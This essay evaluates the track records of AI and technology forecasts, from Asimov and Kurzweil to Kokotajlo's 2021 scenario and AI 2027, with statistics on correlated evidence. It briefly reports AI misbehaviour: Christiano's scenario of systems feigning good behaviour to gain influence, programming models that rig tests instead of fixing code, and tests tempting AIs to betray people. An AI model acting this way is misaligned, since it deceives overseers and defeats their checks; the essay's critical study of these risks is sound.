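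In his report *Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that advanced AI did not have to be a single agent with its own long-term goals. The report described it as a growing collection of services that each do a limited task, including steps in AI research. In a 2023 reassessment, Drexler thought his general model fitted events quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. A harsher judge could object that a few general models now do work that the report would have led readers to expect from many specialised ones.

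*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways people could lose control. In the first, AI systems get better at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, and society slowly loses control over the things it cares about. In the second, some systems learn to seek influence, behave well while that helps them gain it, and eventually stop behaving well. Kokotajlo wrote in *What 2026 looks like* that Christiano's "tales of doom" were quite close to what he wanted from a vignette, though he would have liked more detail.

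Christiano's essay is also hard to grade because it lacks detail. It does imply that AI systems will exploit the gap between what designers measure and what designers want. Researchers have since documented many such cases, including programming models that rig a test instead of fixing the code. But game-playing AIs were already doing this before 2019, so the claim should score low for difficulty.

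The last of the five, *AI 2041* (2021), has a fixed date, but that date is still 15 years away. The book pairs each of ten stories by the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan with an essay on the technology by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The stories include AI tutors and convincing fake videos, which already exist in some form. But they are mostly about how people live with these technologies, and it is too early to judge that.

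Hanson described powerful AI coming from copied brains, Tegmark from a secret team, and Drexler from a network of services. These accounts could not all be right, so a reader in 2019 could not consistently trust serious AI narratives as a class. None of the three centered on language models. Kokotajlo's did, but he wrote it a year after OpenAI released GPT-3, so he had already seen the technology that turned out to matter.

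### Forecasters chosen for other reasons

One way to avoid the selection effect is to choose forecasters for some reason other than their accuracy, then grade as many of their predictions as possible. Karnofsky tried this after the economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers had been at prediction and warned against looking only at those famous for being right. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky says he chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein by googling "the Big Three of science fiction", a phrase he vaguely remembered.

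Arb Research collected 475 files containing about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Its staff searched the files for predictions by hand and with software, and paid contractors to help score them. They ignored the fiction that had made the men famous. Spicer estimates that the work took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the data, which helps explain why so few people have done anything similar.

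The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's hit rates leave out ambiguous claims and near misses. The last column, calculated from his counts, includes them in the total.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, as a share of right and wrong | Right, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
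| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's predictions in Arb's full set looked an average of 36 years ahead and scored a mean of 0.82 out of 2 for correctness. Some of his correct predictions are remarkable. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, called the results not great but not terrible.

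Most of the predictions had no clear date. For these, Arb generally used the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions, so a claim could count as wrong for missing a date its author never had in mind. The difficulty marks are also a little odd, because Clarke was right on 58% of his difficult predictions but only 45% of the rest, and Asimov also did slightly better on the difficult ones. This could be chance, since there were so few difficult predictions, or graders may have been more willing to call a prediction difficult if it had come true.

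Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a larger set of dated predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described life in 2009, 2019 and later. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 and 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine people rated some or all of 172 predictions about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group from a volunteering website rated predictions separately.

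The later exercise used 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement. Armstrong told the volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was (*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*), so a prediction that people will breathe oxygen counts as true. The percentages for 2019 in the table come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and add up to 101 because of rounding.

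| Predictions and graders | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, first group | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| For 2009, second group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil judged 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 to be correct. Nobody else who graded him gave a score close to that. This is a good reason to be careful with Kokotajlo's assessment of his own predictions for 2025 and 2026, even though Kokotajlo graded himself much more harshly than Kurzweil did.

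Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over 20 years than over ten. But different graders could account for a good part of the decline, since two groups who graded the same book's predictions for 2009 differed by 12 percentage points. Asimov's predictions for at least 30 years ahead were more accurate than Kurzweil's for 20. Accuracy depends on how bold the predictions are as well as how far ahead they look.

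Forecasters can easily raise their scores by adding unremarkable predictions, as an example found by a commenter on Armstrong's first post shows. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The commenter marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the only interesting claim was wrong.

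### Karnofsky against Luu

Karnofsky thinks these results are respectable, because the Big Three were professional entertainers who mostly guessed off the cuff, and all but Heinlein still got nearly half of their non-obvious predictions right. He found a similar rate for an older set of forecasts, in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*. One of Kahn's biographers, quoted by Open Philanthropy, called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology. Richard Albright assessed its 100 technology forecasts in 2002 and judged about 45% of them accurate.

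Luke Muehlhauser, Karnofsky's colleague, concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been grossly overconfident, because he read them as 90 to 95% sure of their forecasts. Karnofsky replies that overconfidence is a separate fault. A forecaster who claims to be 95% sure and is right 45% of the time judges their own knowledge poorly, but a reader who lowers the 95% can still learn something from the forecasts.

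Karnofsky argues that recent forecasts about AI should do better than this, because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours on them, considered counterarguments, stated probabilities and practised calibration. He would still take those forecasts seriously if they were only as good as Asimov's, or even Heinlein's, because so much is at stake.

Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger whom Spicer cites for the opposing view, graded a different sample in 2022. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he hadn't chosen them for accuracy either, and he read their predictions strictly. By his count, Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Many of the others had made predictions too vague to score.

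Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up. Luu himself counts a near miss as a miss, and would exclude some of the vague claims that Arb marked as right, such as one that something "may well" happen. He also objects that Armstrong's percentages for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions add up individual votes. When Luu averaged the votes on each prediction, only three of the 105 rounded to "true".

Luu and Armstrong graded different lists of claims by different rules, so Luu's 7% doesn't contradict Armstrong's 42%. Even after treating near misses as misses, Luu agrees that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did much better than the futurists he graded. Strictness explains part of the gap between the two figures, and no level of strictness suits every purpose. An investor who needs to know whether a product will exist in 2019 should grade as strictly as Luu, while someone who wants a rough idea of the next half-century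 can be more generous.

Karnofsky and Luu differ more deeply on method. Karnofsky expects effort and explicit probabilities to improve forecasts. Luu thinks they help only someone who already understands the subject. His example is a model of AI timelines that Karnofsky relied on. The model's chance of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing became. The person who estimated that price wasn't an expert on chips, so Luu thinks the careful modelling around the guess added no real knowledge.

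Luu found that bad forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew the details only superficially, and didn't study their past mistakes. He contrasted them with people who knew their field deeply. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, and Microsoft executives foresaw much of the web's importance in internal memos in the 1990s. But Luu admits that he picked these people because he remembered them as accurate, so the selection effect applies here too and makes his case for expertise weaker than his case against the futurists.

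Karnofsky and Luu also differ on how far ahead people can usefully predict. Karnofsky does not think predictions 30 or more years ahead are hopeless. Luu cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, but Luu doubts that this limit applies to every kind of prediction. Tetlock asked about specific political and economic events, and it was much easier to predict in 1980 that computers would keep getting smaller than in 2005 when a revolution would start.

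Luu seems more convincing about method, and Karnofsky about whether long-range prediction is worth attempting. The 2021 scenario fits Luu's account fairly well, since Kokotajlo did best on language models, which he followed closely, and worst on propaganda and chip factories. But he also relied heavily on one big idea, the continued growth of language models, and Luu regards such reliance as a warning sign.

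### Claims that kept failing

Spicer and Nardo both thought the 2021 scenario's technical claims had done better than its social ones. Arb's data can be used to check whether the same is true of three other authors, because the graders separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The second column is Karnofsky's totals minus his technical counts, and both columns leave out ambiguous claims.

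| Author | Technical claims right | Economic and cultural claims right |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did better on technology. The gap is smallest for Clarke, who supplied most of the data, so we shouldn't expect a gap as large as Asimov's elsewhere.

But some kinds of technical predictions also failed repeatedly, especially those about large machines and construction. Asimov expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road by 2014. Clarke imagined fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea before 2000, and robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. The physicist Gerard O'Neill thought there would be many space colonies by about 2010. Kokotajlo's prediction about new chip factories erred in the same direction, but by much less.

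Predictions about immersive displays did just as badly. Asimov predicted life-size 3-D television inside a transparent cube. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and people would be able to enter a fully convincing artificial world of touch. Every volunteer who rated the claim about touch marked it false. Medical predictions also did poorly. Heinlein predicted that the common cold and cancer would be conquered, and in 2001 Kurzweil thought that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

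Forecasters did better on communications and software. Asimov's phones are one example, and another is Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. A commenter on Armstrong's first post made a similar observation about Kurzweil, who was wrong about carbon nanotube chips but foresaw speech recognition and translation apps that became good enough for everyday use only shortly before 2019.

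A prediction can be right about what technology will make possible and still fail because people don't want to use it yet. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. The technology was ready, but people kept meeting in person until the pandemic forced them online in early 2020. A grader who waited one more year would have marked both claims right, for a reason unrelated to Kurzweil's argument.

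Predictions about AI itself have been both too early and too late. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins its case studies with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped that ten scientists could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer. They were decades too early. Sixty years later, Hanson expected AI progress to come later than it did.

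## Whether the hits show a working method or one correct bet on scaling

People often cite the 2021 scenario as a reason to believe *AI 2027*. The summary of *AI 2027* that Manuel copied onto the Effective Altruism Forum lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it. Scott Alexander went further when he introduced the new scenario on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then partly retracted this with a short list of errors. He added that a reader who missed the 2021 post's date might take it for a slightly muddled history of the years that followed.

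Alexander also said the team had no illusions about being as lucky again. Collier was less relaxed. She finds parts of *AI 2027* implausible, especially in the second half, but the record of the 2021 scenario makes her nervous about dismissing them. Written out in full, the argument that worries her goes roughly like this:

1. The 2021 scenario made specific claims.
2. Those claims were hard to foresee in 2021.
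3. They largely came true.
4. The same lead author used the same method to write *AI 2027*.
5. So *AI 2027* deserves more belief than a similar story by an unknown author.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the record should persuade her that he is generally right. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. Almost everyone could agree with that, so a useful answer has to be more specific.

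### How well the premises hold

The 2021 scenario made claims specific enough to be proved wrong, and some of them were. Karl Popper valued this kind of risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, he admired relativity theory because it "stuck its neck out", which he thought pseudosciences never did. Kokotajlo used almost the same words in 2021 when he challenged critics to produce a rival scenario that took as many risks as his.

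He also wrote before the events, which clearly matters when judging a forecaster, because anyone can write an accurate account of 2022 to 2025 in 2026. Philosophers disagree about whether the order in time matters in itself when judging a theory. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, discusses the common view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if it turns up after someone has proposed the theory. Philosophers have held versions of this view since Leibniz, but *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) argues that the order doesn't matter in itself.

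How hard the claims were to foresee depends on the forecaster. In a discussion with Thane Ruthenis (2025), a LessWrong user who wanted to know how much to trust *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo recalled that the 2021 scenario hadn't seemed very wild to insiders. People he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI told him it was helpful and seemed about right. This fits Spicer's marks, in which the average difficulty of the claims, weighted by how right they were, was about 2.4 out of 5.

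Agreeing with a scenario is much easier than writing one, so Kokotajlo should still get some credit that those insiders shouldn't. But if a few dozen people in 2021 already expected roughly this future, its arrival is evidence for the outlook they shared as well as for his method of writing scenarios.

Spicer marked 54% of the claims for 2022 to 2024 as fully right, which is probably enough to say they "largely came true". The premise about the author and method needs more qualification, because Lifland told Filan that he wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit". Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the main narrative. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later and worked on nearly everything, Romeo Dean made the forecasts about computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

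Kokotajlo thinks *AI 2027* is more cautious than his 2021 scenario because it had several authors, more reviewers and limited space, and the team deleted many subplots and odd ideas. These changes could easily have improved its accuracy. Lifland also has a strong forecasting record, and a second author may catch the first one's mistakes. However, a reader can't simply apply the score of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario to a team that worked differently.

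### One assumption behind many claims

A more serious objection is that most of the hits may follow from a single bet on scaling, the assumption that larger models, trained with more computing power and data, will keep gaining broad abilities. Someone who made that bet in 2021 would have expected bigger models and bigger training bills, and probably also chatbots good enough to sell, a rush of investment and, after a few years, useful assistants. Once the bet proved correct, all of these predictions had a good chance of coming true together.

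Kokotajlo has been open about relying on trends. He told Collier that he had extended trends he found in the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had forecast when the computing power needed for transformative AI would become affordable. In a note to the 2025 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote that he was "basically just using" her forecast of falling costs, although he expected costs to fall about 50% faster in the near term and companies to spend a bit less.

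In that chapter, Kokotajlo predicted a hundredfold fall in the cost of training a giant model. Better methods cut the computing power needed to a tenth of what it was in 2020, and computing power itself becomes ten times cheaper. He later described the underlying trends as the story's "skeleton" and the rest as flesh on the bones.

Statisticians have a way to describe how much evidence such related claims provide. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. For a simple average of n claims, that effective number is

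n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between two claims. If r is 0, learning that one claim came true tells us nothing about the others. If r is 1, they all stand or fall together.

The formula comes from how much an average score would vary by chance. If each claim's score has variance v, the average of n independent scores has variance v/n. When the scores have correlation r, the variance of the average rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Dividing v by that figure gives the number of independent claims whose average would vary just as much.

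Spicer graded 35 claims. If the average correlation between them were 0.3, they would be worth about three independent claims (35 / 11.2 = 3.1). At 0.1 they would be worth about eight, and at 0.5 about two. These correlations are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one, and doing so would take many scenarios.

More claims of the same kind would hardly help. With r at 0.3, 100 claims would count as 3.3 independent ones, and no number of claims could count as more than 1/r, which also rounds to 3.3. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of each added source can fall very quickly when sources depend on each other. The same discount applies to failures, such as the linked claims about propaganda and separate internets.

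An average correlation can hide big differences between claims. Suppose 25 of the 35 claims depend on scaling and have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, while the other ten are uncorrelated with each other and with the scaling claims. The average over all pairs is then about 0.3, but the 25 scaling claims together provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent claims, while the other ten provide as much as ten. An overall hit rate gives most of its weight to the scaling claims, even though they are the less informative group. It would be better to set them aside and look at how the rest did.

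### The claims that scaling doesn't imply

The table sorts the main claims of the 2021 scenario by how closely they follow from the scaling bet. The sorting is a judgement, and several claims could belong one row higher or lower.

| Relation to the scaling bet | Claims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Follows fairly directly | Bigger models trained on images as well as text; training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars; better chatbots | Mostly right |
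| Follows with an assumption about customers | Revenue that covers training costs; hundreds of millions of users; apps that fail at first and work later; useful assistants by 2026 | Mostly right |
| Doesn't follow | Models that reason in notes to themselves and run for longer; export controls; tests that tempt AIs to betray people; agents trained on games; new chip factories that end the shortage; propaganda and separate internets | Mixed |

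Some claims in the bottom row go against a simple version of the bet. Kokotajlo expected interest to move from size to longer reasoning by 2025, while someone who believed only that bigger models would be better would have predicted bigger models every year.

Thane also noticed that the scenario as a whole includes language models' failures along with their successes, such as apps that don't quite work, trouble acting independently, a shortage of new ideas, and alarming demonstrations that people shrug off. Someone relying only on a belief in scaling wouldn't have predicted these problems.

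Suppose there are only two possible explanations for the scenario's success. Either Kokotajlo has a generally sound method, which also works on questions unrelated to scaling, or he made one lucky bet on scaling and guessed the rest. Scaling did continue, so the claims that follow from it would have come true about equally often under both explanations and can't help us choose between them.

The remaining claims can. Say they come true 60% of the time if the method is sound and 30% of the time if he made a lucky bet. These rates are invented. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results under the first explanation divided by their probability under the second. Each correct claim multiplies it by 0.6/0.3, or 2, and each wrong claim multiplies it by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. For six independent claims this gives:

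| Right out of six | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a sound method, if it started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 5 | 18 | 95% |

The bottom row of the earlier table contains six groups of claims. Kokotajlo was right about longer reasoning, export controls (ignoring the date) and betrayal tests, and wrong about games, chip factories and propaganda. Three right out of six gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so a reader who started at 50% confidence that the method was sound would move to 60%.

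That result depends heavily on which claims we choose. If we replaced the claim about games with the claim that AI wouldn't speed up world economic growth by 2026, the score would be four out of six and the ratio would jump to 5.2. The claim about growth was easy, so it should count for less than the one it replaced, but the example gives every claim equal weight. Anyone choosing six claims now also knows how they turned out, which could bias the choice.

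The assumed success rates matter just as much. A well-informed guesser might have got 45% of such claims right, not 30%. Three right out of six would then give a ratio of about 0.9, very slight evidence against the sound method. Five out of six would still favour it, but only by a factor of three.

Even a large change in our confidence in an author's method produces a smaller change in our confidence in a particular prediction. Suppose we would give a claim in a new scenario a 40% chance of being true if the author's method were sound and 10% if the author had just been lucky. A reader who considers the two explanations equally likely starts at 25%. Three correct predictions out of six would raise that to 28%, and five out of six would raise it to 38%. Both increases are real but limited, and the 2021 scenario seems to justify something closer to the smaller one.

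### Whether the bet was the skill

A defender of Kokotajlo could reply that the example unfairly treats the scaling bet as luck, when choosing that bet in 2021 was the hard part. Many people who knew the field didn't choose it, and Kokotajlo told Collier that over the past decade the "sensible moderates" on AI had kept getting "wrecked". Collier, who calls herself a sensible moderate by instinct, agreed that their record wasn't good.

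This reply is good, and for some readers it may be worth more than all the other evidence. If 80% of people with good judgement about AI would have made the scaling bet in 2021, and only 20% of people without good judgement, then making the bet gives a likelihood ratio of four in favour of good judgement. Those percentages are also invented, but four is well above the 1.5 for the six unrelated claims.

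However, the bet supports his judgement about AI rather than his method, since the friends at OpenAI and Anthropic who thought the scenario seemed about right had presumably made much the same bet without writing a story. It is also only one bet, and a person who correctly picked the direction of one very important trend may or may not pick the next one.

Another reply is that, even after betting on scaling, Kokotajlo still had to work out the steps from text predictors to chatbots, written reasoning and agents, and roughly when each would come. Other people who were optimistic about the same technology got different answers. Kokotajlo says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a few others at Anthropic and OpenAI had expected AGI to have arrived already.

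The order of these steps was more constrained than it may look. A model has to generate sensible text before its notes to itself are useful, and it has to complete several actions in a row before anyone can trust it to make a purchase. Predicting how long each step would take and what wouldn't work in the meantime was more impressive, though Kokotajlo himself attributes his timing partly to luck.

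Writing the story also led him to questions he would not have reached by extrapolating trends. He told Collier that he only thought about what chatbots would say about their own nature when he got to that part of the scenario. People now argue about this a great deal, though his answer was only partly right. The clearest benefit of the method that doesn't depend on scaling may be that it helped him find an important question early, even if it didn't give him a reliable answer.

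Thane asked whether Kokotajlo had made unusually good predictions, or had paid attention to the right things when nobody else did and then made "fairly basic" extrapolations. He asked because others now pay attention to those things too. *AI 2027* seemed ordinary to him, close to what well-informed people already expected, and he wondered whether he would have thought the same of the 2021 scenario if he had known as much about AI then.

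Kokotajlo guessed that about two-thirds of the difference came from Thane having learned more since 2021, and the other third from *AI 2027* being more cautious. He didn't accept that attention and skill were alternatives. In his experience, the best way to make unusually good predictions is to look at the right things while others look elsewhere, and then extrapolate simply.

That is a reasonable account of 2021, but it gives *AI 2027* less of an advantage, because many people now watch the same measurements of AI progress and extend the same lines. This matters a lot to an investor who wants to beat the market, since a forecast that everyone has already read won't make money. A reader who only wants to know what will happen has less reason to care, because a forecast doesn't become less accurate when other people agree with it.

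Such a reader should still be careful about giving weight to the number of people who agree. If hundreds of well-informed people find *AI 2027* plausible, their agreement is probably much weaker evidence than if they had formed their opinions independently. They look at the same charts and read each other's posts, and some will have got their expectations from Kokotajlo.

### What carries over to AI 2027

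In the first part of *AI 2027*, as in the 2021 scenario, models improve, companies spend more on them, and agents become more useful. Kokotajlo's record is relevant to this part, but the 2021 scenario isn't needed to establish that scaling continued, since measurements of the models show it directly.

The later chapters of *AI 2027* depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. The published 2021 scenario ends before any such loop begins. When Kokotajlo and colleagues posted *AI 2027* on LessWrong, Kokotajlo wrote in the introduction that he had meant to continue the 2021 story to AGI and beyond but "chickened out".

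In the published chapters of *What 2026 looks like*, AI contributes very little to AI research. The models of 2025 offer ideas for making AI safe, but most of these are what Kokotajlo called "plausible-sounding-garbage". The closest thing to a feedback loop is in the 2024 chapter, where AI helps design the chips that AI runs on. The effect is small but growing, and Kokotajlo now thinks he overestimated it. This counts against him only weakly, because the feedback in *AI 2027* comes mostly from better software.

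The feedback can arguably be treated as a continuation of the 2021 story. In a later comment, Kokotajlo asked readers to list the abilities an AI would need to speed up AI research, and to tell him if any weren't already present in his 2026 chapter, "at least in some weak but rapidly-strengthening form". If nothing essential is missing, correctly foreseeing the abilities of 2026 is already much of what it takes to foresee what comes next.

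We can't tell from a list of abilities how fast AI will improve itself. Suppose each improvement takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, because the easy discoveries come first, and the first improvement takes four months. If each improvement makes research 1.8 times as fast, each step is shorter than the last, and ten steps take about 20 months. If each makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the steps get longer, and ten of them take about 11 years. AI helps to improve itself in both cases, but only the first resembles *AI 2027*.

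Lifland doesn't claim to know which case we are in. He told Filan that if there is a fast intelligence explosion, it will probably come from "research taste", the judgement that lets a good researcher choose which experiments to run. He thinks the most important number is how quickly AI systems gain this judgement as they become more capable in general. As far as he knew, there was essentially no public research on it.

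His own forecast is correspondingly wide. He gives even odds that the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) will take under two years, and roughly a 20% chance that it will take ten years or more. The same step takes about one year in *AI 2027*.

FutureSearch, which also contributed forecasts to *AI 2027*, expects this stage to take much longer than it does in the scenario. Contributors could agree on the early chapters and still disagree about the loop, so it is hard to see how success with the early chapters could settle that disagreement.

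Even forecasting automated coding takes more than extrapolating a trend. Lifland's team relies heavily on the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The simplest extrapolation assumes the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. In the team's original model, Lifland gave that a 45% chance and gave another 45% to a faster pattern in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. He later raised the faster pattern to 90%.

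His main reason is conceptual. If an AI eventually beats the best humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite, and steady doubling would never reach that. He admits that this belief doesn't depend much on past data, although he gives some weight to how well the curve fits the data.

The forecast depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 99% as long, that happens after 33 years. Lifland's model measures progress by computing power and better algorithms, so these times assume that both grow steadily. Kokotajlo had no such curve in 2021, and we can't infer from his record which percentage is right.

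We may not learn much from events before the feedback starts either. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion and people who think things will be more complicated make much the same predictions until "strong AGI" arrives. If so, accurate predictions about 2025 and 2026 would support both camps equally. One reader of the newsletter called *AI 2027* "really two stories", one in which things carry on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which everything changes at once. The reader said that the first doesn't imply the second.

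Lifland thought the newsletter's claim was too strong. He expects a lot of evidence to appear before AGI, but thinks people will have to look for it, run informative experiments and interpret the results carefully. He worries that many won't change their minds because there may be no obvious "smoking guns". The newsletter's author accepted the point and changed the text to say that the two views don't diverge "much".

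Kokotajlo also thinks *AI 2027* was the harder forecast in an important sense. It covers fewer years than the 2021 scenario but more technological transitions. In it, very large groups of agents learn to work together, models begin to learn continuously, new designs replace the current ones, and then the intelligence explosion begins. He told Thane that the 2021 scenario dealt with fairly "business-as-usual" progress and its effects on society. He said it will be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looks as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 scenario did in 2025.

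How much to believe the later chapters therefore depends heavily on how likely they seemed before anyone considered the track record. Collier made this point with the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo dislikes the saying because he thinks people apply it to whatever they already disagree with. His example was economists who rule out growth above 10% a year because it has never happened. He said that growth rates have risen over history, and that complicated things such as grass and rabbits can reproduce in weeks.

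Kokotajlo argued that the same economists would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history, anyone who predicted they wouldn't live through an industrial revolution would have been right. Kokotajlo granted this and agreed that every extra layer of speculation makes a story less likely.

The earlier arithmetic also applies to the feedback loop. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster with a sound method has a 25% chance of being right about the loop, and a forecaster who was merely lucky with scaling has a 20% chance. The numbers are close because neither forecaster has a past trend in automated research to work from. Getting three of the six unrelated claims right would then raise the reader's confidence in the loop forecast from 22.5% to 23%, and getting five right would raise it to just under 25%.

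## How surveys, tournaments and sceptics did over the same years

In August 2021, the month Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published a more conventional set of AI forecasts. He had commissioned them from Hypermind, a company that pays people to forecast. They help us judge the scenario, because a correct prediction is much more impressive if other informed people got the same thing wrong.

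The forecasts covered four benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI models. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt singled out MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of the MATH problems by the end of June 2022 and about half by mid-2025. The best model at the end of June 2022 solved 50.3%, so roughly four years of expected progress took one year. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU.

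Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty the forecasters could express, which may have made them look slightly worse than they were. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also expected less progress than there was, and he suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. When his group first released MATH, somebody told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

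### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much bigger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. Most superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting contest, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The participants made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds.

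By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
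| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups did badly, though the experts did better. This gives some support to Luu's view that knowing a subject matters more than general forecasting technique. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both technologies involve big physical projects that forecasters expected too soon, as Kokotajlo did with chip factories.

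Individual participants were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot but still didn't clearly beat the rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule, but the result still makes Kokotajlo's reliance on trends in 2021 look sensible. It also means scenarios should meet a harder standard, beating simple extrapolation as well as other people's guesses.

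The organisers wanted to know whether accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range views to trust. It didn't, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. If the same is true of scenario writers, a good record on chatbots and training costs is little help in deciding whether to believe their account of superintelligence. But many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and more questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

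### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, the group behind the 2021 vignettes, has also surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In the first survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared these predictions with what had happened and thought the researchers had been "just right" overall. AI had progressed more slowly than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. Researchers surveyed in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, were less accurate.

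The next survey shows how sensitive the answers are to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the views of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date from the 2022 survey. When the same researchers were asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, the corresponding date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so anyone comparing a scenario with "what experts expect" can choose between two dates 69 years apart.

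AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that an AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though confirming the result could take several years. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

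### The AI 2025 survey

The AI 2025 survey produced much better forecasts. AI Digest, the website Lifland co-founded, asked people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. It got 421 usable responses, mostly from people who had heard about the survey on X or through the site's newsletter.

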